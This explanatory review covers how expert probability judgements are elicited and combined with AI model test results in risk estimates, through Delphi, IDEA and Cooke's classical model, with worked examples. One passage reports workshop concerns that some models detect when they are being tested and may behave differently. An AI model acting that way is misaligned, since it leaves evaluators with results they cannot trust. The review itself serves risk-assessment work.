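# Combining structured expert judgement with model test results in AI risk estimates

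## Expert probabilities, test results and the risk both are meant to inform

People who estimate the risks of artificial intelligence use both probabilities that experts state and the results of tests on AI models, and the two can conflict. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology specialists to predict the results of a laboratory trial. The median respondent expected 27% of novices with access to large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) to complete three core tasks, compared with 12% of novices with the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the tasks.

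These percentages are shares of beginners who finished laboratory exercises, not risk estimates. Governments and AI developers want to know how likely a serious real-world harm is, how large it would be, and how much a given AI model changes either. Nobody can look this up, so assessors use expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts and combining them. The method is older than AI risk assessment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. AI assessors also have a growing number of test results, but no settled rule for combining them with the experts' answers.

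### The quantity wanted

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take that definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and apply it to events that AI causes or makes worse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write it as a product:

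risk = (how often someone starts the chain of events) × (probability that the chain runs to its end) × (harm if it does)

In an invented example, criminals without AI attempt one type of cyberattack 40 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so the expected damage is 40 × 0.05 × $2 million = $4 million a year. With a certain AI model available, they make 60 attempts a year and 8% succeed, which raises the expected damage to $9.6 million. The marginal risk, the part that AI adds, is $5.6 million a year.

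Testing the model might give us some information about the move from 5% to 8%. The move from 40 attempts to 60 depends on who wants to attack and whether AI leads more of them to try, which we can't learn by measuring a model's skill. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and object to treating them as its output.

The $4 million is the baseline risk, meaning the estimated risk when AI gives no meaningful help. The baseline matters a great deal because doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance adds far more risk than doubling a one-in-a-million chance. In forecasting surveys, "baseline" often has a looser meaning. Parry and colleagues, for example, report a "baseline" probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, but this is the forecast for that year given whatever AI models are available by then. Subtracting such a figure from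 a forecast that assumes a powerful model can understate what AI adds, because the forecasters may already have allowed for some AI help.

### What tests measure and what experts state

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI models. Murray and colleagues build their method on benchmarks because they are cheap, can be rerun on every new model and give comparable scores. But a score describes only the model. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in early 2025 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This result does not show whether a beginner could get those answers out of the model, recognise the good ones and carry them out by hand, and Hong and colleagues point out that current biology benchmarks do not cover this.

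Low benchmark scores are stronger evidence of low risk than high scores are of high risk. As long as models did worse than experts, a developer could cite the low scores as a reason to think the danger was small. Once models outperform experts on most of the available tests, as METR reports they have in biology, the high scores don't establish whether the danger is large.

An uplift study is an experiment comparing people who have AI access with people who do not. Most assign access at random, so researchers can attribute a difference in success to the AI and not to the sort of person who chooses to use it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and discussed 16 studies with them, 15 of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants. They also call the name a misnomer, because some of these studies find no improvement.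 According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute associates the term "uplift studies" with help for bad actors, while OpenAI has used "uplift" for the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human participants in the comparison.

Uplift studies come closer to measuring the actual risk than benchmarks do, but they still measure a proxy. They use volunteers in place of attackers, a safe task in place of the harmful one, and a few weeks in place of however long a determined group would persist. METR adds that a trial measures both the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it, so a poor result could reflect either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that the "no AI" comparison group may be exposed to AI anyway, because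 search engines now include AI features and participants may use commercial AI tools after hours.

An expert, unlike a test, can directly answer the question decision-makers ask, but the answer is a belief. Tests do not measure the real-world event itself, so the expert must use judgement to get from the test results to the event. The distance between the two may be called the inference gap.

### Reading an expert's numbers

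*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. This figure expresses a degree of belief, not how often such epidemics have occurred. A specialist who gives it finds the event about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with three red balls and 997 white ones. Two experts can look at the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either having miscalculated.

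A single number doesn't show how uncertain an expert is about a quantity such as a success rate or a sum of money, so elicitors ask for quantiles. A quantile is the value below which the expert places a given share of the probability. An expert estimating how many of 100 novices will finish a task might give 4 as the 5% quantile, 15 as the 50% quantile (the median) and 40 as the 95% quantile. This means she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 4 and a 5% chance that it is above 40, so her 90% range is 4 to 40.

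Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. If an expert is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events she considers 10% likely will happen, and about nine in ten of her 90% ranges will contain the true value. Experts are commonly miscalibrated, mostly because their ranges are too narrow. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compares experts' ranges with the true answers to 11 questions. Every expert was overconfident to some degree, and the true value lay outside the body of their individual distributions more than half the time. A calibrated expert answering 11 unrelated questions should miss with about one 90% range, and would miss with six or more only about three times in 10,000. Elicitors try to design around this overconfidence. *Health Opportunity Costs*, which surveyed clinicians and policy staff, used 80% ranges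 because people tend to be less overconfident about those.

A wide range can also reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, separate aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. If we knew that each attack succeeds with probability 5%, 20 independent attacks would still produce no successes 36% of the time and several successes at other times. More research would not remove that variation. If we do not know whether the probability is 5% or 15%, research such as a model test could reduce the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues intend their experts' ranges to express only epistemic uncertainty. Kutej and Rass reserve the word "ignorance" for a further case, where nobody has thought of the relevant outcome or mechanism, and no range covers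 that case.

Waiting to see which experts are right hardly works for rare catastrophes. The specialists who put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year raised their median to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models had gained several stated capabilities. The probability of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the true figure is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.13, which is close to no evidence, although the two estimates differ fivefold. Checking the experts sooner requires comparing their judgements with something other than whether an epidemic occurs.

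### Three kinds of data and no agreed way to join them

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper sorts the inputs to a risk estimate into experimental data (benchmarks, simulations and other evaluations), historical data (incident reports and other observations) and expert judgement.

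Experimental data are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for estimating how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. The participants also complained that models score so near the top of some benchmarks that the scores no longer separate them, that some models detect a test and may behave differently in it, that some developers game or under-report results, and that there is no standard format for reporting them. They were more hopeful about open-ended evaluations that resemble real attacks, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks.

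Historical data are useful because they record harm that actually happened. Modellers can use them to set starting values and to check whether a model would have reproduced past losses. But sources disagree widely about damages, reports seldom describe the tools an attacker used, and it is hard to say how much of an incident was due to AI. There is no historical record for the worst catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues also expect data on attacks without AI help to become scarce as attackers make AI part of their ordinary work, which would leave modellers without a historical baseline. Estimates of uplift may then have to come from experiments with recruited participants.

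Expert judgement can fill almost any gap, including the most important ones, but it is slow, expensive and prone to bias, and it normally needs an experienced facilitator. It also depends on the other two sources, because experts struggle to give informed answers without data to calibrate on. Jackson and colleagues describe the heavy use of elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations.

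That dependence makes the evidence harder to combine. An expert may give a high probability of harm because she read last month's benchmark results. If an analyst then raises her estimate because of the same results, the analyst counts that evidence twice. Jackson and colleagues think combining all three types of data is desirable, but they say that how to select and aggregate them in a principled way is an open problem. Regulators have not solved it either. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

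### Four routes to a combined estimate

Analysts can score experts by asking them to predict test results that are not yet known, then give more weight to those who predicted well. Parry and colleagues ranked their respondents on 12 such predictions. The best-scoring fifth gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% in the full sample. The middle half of that group's answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a spread far larger than the difference between the two medians. The approach also assumes that people who are good at predicting trials are also good at predicting epidemics, which nobody has been able to verify.

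Analysts can also include the test result in the question as a condition. Murray and colleagues ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest that its AI model could solve. The answer is a conditional estimate. Repeating the question for harder tasks gives a curve that an analyst can use to look up the probability for a new model's score. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the biosecurity survey is an estimate of the same type. Because these probabilities are still the experts' beliefs, the curve can be wrong even when the benchmark score is exact.

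A more mathematical route treats test results as data that update the panel's estimate. The panel's distribution before the test is the prior, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the distribution after the test:

posterior ∝ prior × probability of the observed result

Suppose half of a panel thinks 10% of novices with AI help would complete a task, and the other half thinks 30% would. In a trial, 5 of 50 succeed. That result is about 336 times as probable under the 10% view as under the 30% view, so the probability of the 30% view falls from 50% to 0.3%. The trial can change the estimate this much because it measures the same quantity the panel estimated. If the panel had instead estimated the probability of an epidemic, an analyst would first need to estimate how probable each trial result is if an epidemic is coming and if one is not, and those estimates would again have to come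 from experts.

The last option is to report the panel's estimate and the test results side by side, without merging them. This fits METR's view that trials may be "first among equals", but that policymakers should look at the whole portfolio of evidence. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that when risk models built on different assumptions diverge, the divergence helps to identify which assumptions drive the result. Side-by-side reporting shows disagreement that an average would hide. However, it leaves the hardest part, reconciling the two, to readers, who may pick whichever number suits them.

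## Running the panel: the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

The way an expert panel is run affects the estimate it produces, however an analyst plans to combine that estimate with test results. A common approach is the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Two of them, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, described an early experiment in a 1963 paper. The IDEA protocol is a newer variant with a moderated discussion and a fixed format for the questions.

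### From the invitation to the last round

Organisers usually choose experts by credentials, experience or reputation, but these are weak guides to who will estimate well. For *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 participants to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density or the number of warm-water days, and scored the predictions against later measurements. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the median man's 80% ranges contained the true value only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the median woman. Hemming and colleagues would therefore invite anyone who knows enough to understand the questions. That advice may not hold for every subject, since *Aggregating predictions from experts*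 (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) cites a good deal of research in which experts forecast better than novices.

Each question should have only one reading and an answer that someone can later look up, so it should specify a date, a unit and a source for the answer. Such questions are hard to write. The agencies that collect the reef data reviewed the 14 questions in advance, but answers to two of them still varied widely because the wording was ambiguous. Nobody could score a third, about stranded turtles, because the data collection and reporting methods changed during the study.

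The experts then answer on their own, ideally with written reasons. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons, and each expert either keeps their first answer or changes it. At this stage, one participant in the reef study lowered their estimate of starfish density from 60 per survey tow to 0.6, which was closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Organisers can fix the number of rounds in advance, or continue until the answers stop changing or the panel reaches a preset level of agreement. A fixed number is safer if the aim is accuracy, because a panel can agree on a wrong answer and waiting for agreement puts pressure on whoever disagrees.

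In the reef study, the second round helped individuals much more than it helped group averages. Of the 58 people who stayed for it, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. When the median group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time.

Most of the gain came from averaging. On the study's error score, where 0 is perfect, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group scored 0.032. After the discussion, the median group scored 0.027. Hemming and colleagues had no control group that revised its answers without feedback, so this last improvement might come from people reconsidering their answers rather than from the discussion. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, cites other research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate.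 Still, based on the reef study, an analyst with no time for a second round would get most of the benefit by averaging several private first estimates.

### The IDEA protocol and its four questions

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts investigate the question and give a private first estimate, discuss the group's results, and give a private second estimate, which the organisers aggregate. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) distinguishes mathematical aggregation, where a formula combines separate answers, from behavioural aggregation, where the group talks until it settles on a shared one. IDEA includes discussion but aggregates the estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. The facilitator uses the discussion to check whether experts have read the question differently and to draw out the reasons for the highest and lowest answers. Murray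 and colleagues use the protocol for their risk models, including those for cyberattacks, and *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* used it with 33 participants to score issues in AI and national security.

For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. Starting with the extremes discourages her from picking a best guess and adding a little on each side. She chooses her own confidence level because earlier research cited by Hemming and colleagues found that people were less overconfident when they had to state their own. The organisers later convert every range to the same confidence level.

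The conversion stretches or shrinks the range around the best guess:

rescaled lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (target ÷ stated confidence)

rescaled highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (target ÷ stated confidence)

Suppose the question is how many of 100 novices with AI access will finish a laboratory task. Expert A answers 5, 33 and 12, and is 70% confident in her range. For a 90% target, the multiplier is 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.29. Her lower distance grows from 7 to 9 and her upper distance from 21 to 27, which gives a 90% range of 3 to 39. If she had been only 50% confident, the formula would have put the lower end at −0.6 novices, and the organisers would have cut it off at zero. Here she is with two other invented experts:

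| | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Stated confidence | Rescaled 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 33 | 12 | 70% | 3 to 39 |
| Expert B | 11 | 38 | 23 | 90% | 11 to 38 |
| Expert C | 2 | 10 | 4 | 60% | 1 to 13 |
| Panel average | | | 13 | | 5 to 30 |

The rescaling is crude. If A's uncertainty followed a bell curve, moving from 70% to 90% would require a multiplier of about 1.59, so the formula makes her range too narrow and reintroduces some overconfidence. Hemming and colleagues, who used an 80% target, defend it as a simple way to make answers comparable for the discussion, and they tell participants to correct any rescaled range they don't believe. That correction matters more when the range will be used in a risk estimate.

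When the ends of the ranges are averaged, disagreement between experts doesn't widen the panel's range. That range is 25 novices wide, the average of the three individual widths (36, 27 and 12), even though B and C disagree sharply. Averaging the experts' probabilities would widen the result when they disagree, but it can widen it too much. McAndrew and colleagues describe a proof that averaging well-calibrated distributions this way produces one that is too wide. Murray and colleagues take medians after the first round to limit the influence of outliers, and some IDEA studies weight experts by their record. Any formula may produce a distribution that no expert holds, which *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* treats as a drawback when an analyst wants a prior for Bayes' rule.

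### Biases the procedure reduces and biases it leaves

The procedure mainly guards against overconfidence, anchoring and deference (going along with a senior or forceful colleague). Private estimates and anonymous feedback make deference harder. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used IDEA to forecast whether social science findings would replicate, adds that the group does not have to agree, because its estimates are averaged mathematically.

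Anchoring means giving an estimate too close to a number one has already seen, even an irrelevant one. It is difficult to avoid because experts need background information, and any figure in it can become an anchor. Hemming and colleagues included past data only where it was publicly available and the question would be unclear without it. Murray and colleagues give each expert the full risk model and all the information about the AI capabilities in question. Their experts can hardly judge what a test result implies without seeing it, but showing it gives the organisers' choice of figures more influence on the answers. People also anchor on their own earlier answers. In the reef study, the median participant changed only three of 13 best guesses in the second round, even though the organisers sent blank forms for it.

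Shared sources are a bigger problem, and more rounds can make it worse. Averaging works because one expert's error partly cancels another's, but experts who have read the same papers tend to be wrong in the same direction. If each expert's error has a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the error of an average over n experts has standard deviation

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

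If each expert's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 percentage points, averaging ten independent experts reduces it to 3.2 points. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten experts reduces it only to 7.4 points, and averaging 272 reduces it to 7.1. Discussion gives all the experts the same arguments, which can correct mistakes but can also raise the correlation. *Reconciliation of expert priors* notes that the standard use of IDEA assumes independent judgements, and McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the open problems of combining forecasts.

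Organisers also cannot control who accepts an invitation. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than colleagues who decline, and no formula for averaging their answers corrects for this bias.

Small panels seem workable, since groups of five to nine people in the reef study did about as well as all 58 pooled together. But losing one person can change a small panel's result considerably. If expert C dropped out of the invented panel above, the average best guess would rise from 13 to 17.5. Hemming and colleagues lost 24% of their participants between rounds and advise recruiting 10 to 12 people to allow for dropouts.

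### The Delphi of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 types of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 of them took part. Others nominated themselves through a public form. Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

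Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers and one another's anonymous comments, some with an AI-generated summary. The later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in. This saved time but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, which is unhelpful if people already cling to their first estimates.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity:

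| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

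The intervals show roughly how much the mean would change with a different draw of similar experts, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth. The interval for false information extends below the 10% mark, so a different draw could put its mean under 10%. A worried minority can also raise a mean substantially. If eight experts say 5% and two say 60%, the mean is 16% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

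"Catastrophic" covered ten kinds of harm. It could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. One panellist still treated about $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently dividing $100 billion by five, and pointed out that scams in Australia alone already cost around $10 billion a year. By that standard, a catastrophe may be little more than the continuation of existing losses. Another panellist asked whether "harm" meant the total, which would include the baseline, or only the difference from a world without AI, which would be the marginal risk.

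Saeri and colleagues published these objections in a supplement. On the scale, they concede that $100 billion, a million deaths and authoritarian rule may not be equally severe, and they suggest a separate Delphi to agree on a better one. They also acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be unusually concerned, and that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (generalists with a documented record of accurate forecasts). They used domain experts because, they argue, generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

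Saeri and colleagues are less cautious about what follows from the numbers. They call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, citing guidelines for dams, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, repeats the claim. But they also say that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks. A safety limit for dams applies to how often dams actually fail, so the panel's figures can't establish that AI exceeds such a limit, though they are a good reason to investigate these risks.

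### Checking the 10% figure

Outside forecasts are only a weak check on the panel's 10% estimate because they cover different events. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude, and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question's death threshold is far below the panel's one million, and agreement within a factor of ten would allow a true figure of 1%. Forecasting tournaments gave far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for far larger disasters, in one case 800 million deaths.

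Waiting until 2030 won't settle it either. Suppose each of the 18 risks really had a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be surprising only if the risks were independent. The panel did not estimate how the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues warn against taking the 18 figures to mean that at least one catastrophe is highly probable. If something bad happens, people may still disagree about whether AI caused it and whether, for example, a loss of democratic norms was large enough to count.

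Model tests could supply evidence sooner, but the organisers did not ask for probabilities conditional on any test result. Each expert made their own assumptions about AI capabilities. According to the summary of comments on AI systems pursuing their own goals, for example, one expert expected models to complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own by 2030. Others may have assumed much more or much less. If a model reached that level in 2027, an analyst could not tell from the panel's answers whether to raise the 21.5% estimate to 25% or 50%, or to leave it unchanged because the experts had already allowed for that progress.

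## Weighting experts by their record: Cooke's classical model

Every rating in the Delphi of 272 AI experts counted equally, whatever the rater's record as a forecaster. An analyst who has tested the experts can instead give more weight to those who did well. In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to do this, now called the classical model. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies it to language models in place of people.

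The method needs two sets of questions. The target questions are those the study is meant to answer. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Barons and Aspinall (2019), in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, asked ten specialists about past changes in food prices and then about prices after Brexit, and used the first set of answers to weight the second. In AI risk assessment, unpublished test results might serve as calibration questions.

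### Scoring calibration

For each calibration question, the expert states her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these intervals, from lowest to highest, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N questions, the analyst works out the share of true answers that fell into each interval, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and measures how far these shares are from p:

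I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds zero. I(s, p) is zero when the shares match p and grows as they move away from p.

Even a well-calibrated expert will rarely match p exactly, so the analyst has to allow for luck. If she is calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (three and not four, because the shares must add up to one). The calibration score is

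C = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p)

This is a p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would match p at least this badly. It is not the probability that the expert is calibrated.

Suppose two invented experts answer ten calibration questions:

| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | I(s, p) | 2N × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
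|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.057 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For A, the two outer intervals each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) = 0.069 and the two inner ones each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) = −0.047, which adds up to 0.044. Her score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect match would require 0.5 answers in each outer interval and 4.5 in each inner one. B's 90% ranges missed the true value on seven of the ten questions, which is very hard to explain by bad luck.

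### From scores to weights

An expert can avoid missing by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this background range that the expert's four intervals take up, then

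information on one question = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃ ÷ r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄ ÷ r₄)

An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. Her information score K is the average over the calibration questions, and her weight is

w ∝ C × K if C is at least the cutoff α, and w = 0 otherwise

where the analyst rescales the weights to add up to one. Say that B's ranges are so narrow that his information score is 1.8, three times A's 0.6. A's product is 0.83 × 0.6 = 0.50 and B's is 0.0001 × 1.8 = 0.0002, so B gets about 0.04% of the weight. Calibration nearly always dominates in this way, because it varies so much more than information does. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

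The software, not the analyst, chooses the cutoff α. It tries different values, scores each resulting pool on the calibration questions as if the pool were one more expert, and keeps the value that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. Any cutoff between 0.0001 and 0.83 would remove B from the pool.

The weights above are global: an expert's weight is the same on every question. Analysts more often use item weights, which replace the expert's average information score with her score on each question. An expert who gives a wide range because she knows little about one topic then loses influence only on that topic.

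### Why exaggeration shouldn't pay

An expert who narrows her ranges to gain influence can lose nearly all her weight. Suppose her real uncertainty follows a bell curve and she halves every range. About 41% of the true answers will then fall outside her 90% ranges, instead of 10%. With 20 questions, four answers would typically fall below her ranges and four above, giving a calibration score of 0.006. With honest ranges, one would typically fall on each side, giving a score of 1. Halving the ranges would only roughly double her information score, which is far too little to make up for the drop in calibration. Ranges that are too wide lower the information score and, if no true answers fall outside them, eventually the calibration score too.

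Statisticians call a score proper if an expert gets her best expected result by stating what she believes. Colson and Cooke claim this property only for the long run, over many questions. With ten questions, the same exaggeration typically lowers her calibration score from 0.83 to 0.10, a much milder penalty. The proof also requires the cutoff, so weights without a cutoff lack the guarantee.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, consider an expert who knows every answer exactly. Her ranges would be tiny and always contain the truth. If half the true answers fell just below her medians and half just above, she would score 0.55 for calibration on ten questions, less than A, and only 0.015 on fifty. Her high information score would more than make up for this with ten questions, but might not with fifty. An AI risk panel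 is unlikely to include such an expert, but the example shows that the calibration score measures how well an expert's stated uncertainty fits her errors, not how much she knows.

### Pooling ranges for an AI risk question

Now suppose the analyst asks A and B how many of 100 attempts at one type of cyberattack would succeed if the criminals had a certain AI model. A answers 4, 10 and 24 for her three quantiles, and B answers 32, 38 and 44. The classical model takes a weighted average of their distributions: for any number x, the pool's probability of a result below x is w(A) times A's probability plus w(B) times B's. With probability spread evenly inside each interval, the results are:

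| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4 | 10 | 24 | 13 |
| Expert B | 32 | 38 | 44 | 37 |
| Equal weights | 5 | 27 | 43 | 25 |
| Classical model | 4 | 10 | 24 | 13 |

With 60 attempts a year and $2 million of damage per success, equal weights give an expected loss of about $30 million a year, while the classical model's weights give about $15 million, half as much.

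The equal-weight pool has a very wide range, and its median of 27 lies in a gap that both experts consider unlikely. The classical pool is just A's answer, so if B is right, it understates the risk by nearly two thirds. A reader who sees only the pooled range wouldn't know that the experts disagreed.

Averaging the ends of the ranges, as in the IDEA example earlier, is worse than either. It gives a 90% range of 18 to 34, but A puts only a 21% probability on that range and B only 17%. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of their 33 studies, ranges averaged this way fitted the true answers so badly that a statistical test at the 5% level would reject them. An analyst who prefers equal weights should therefore average the distributions.

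### Do performance weights predict better?

By 2006, analysts had completed 45 commissioned studies with the classical model. Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens published the data, and as Dong and colleagues recount, performance weights outscored equal weights in 44 of the 45 studies. In 27, they beat both equal weights and the single best expert. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Cooke and Goossens scored the pools on the same questions that had set the weights, and by the same measure, calibration times information. Experts who did well on those questions got more weight, so the weighted pools would be expected to score well on them too.

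Robert Clemen made this objection in 2008 and ran a fairer test. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested the pool on the removed question. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights. When they extended it to 40 studies, they found no significant advantage.

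Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another thinks 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives tails a pooled probability of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight on the remaining tosses, and the pooled probability of the missing tail drops to 32%. Removing any other toss has the same effect, so over ten tosses the likelihood falls to about a hundredth of its value under equal weights. The bias is real, but the example suits his argument because both experts are equally wrong and equal weights happen to give exactly the right answer. It also shows how easily a single result can change the weights.

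Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested the pool on the other 20%. With ten questions there are 45 ways to choose the eight, and they averaged over all of them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, compared with 32 of 33 when the same questions both set and tested the weights. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of 26 or more wins would be about 0.001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and performance weights won in 42. Those 49 include the earlier 33, so the two results are not independent. But if none of the earlier results changed, performance weights won in all 16 added studies.

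The advantage comes from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pools had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54), but their much higher information scores made up for it. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. A planner forecasting food prices may accept slightly less reliable ranges if they are much narrower. Someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe mostly cares about the upper end, and for them a range that is too narrow can do more harm than one that is too wide.

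Performance weighting improves best guesses by less than the reported 65% implies. Cooke and colleagues measured that improvement against an average of the experts' medians, whose error was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median. But the average's error was also 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool's median. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for full ranges and pooling their distributions, and the equal-weight pool's error was only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's. Here too, the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

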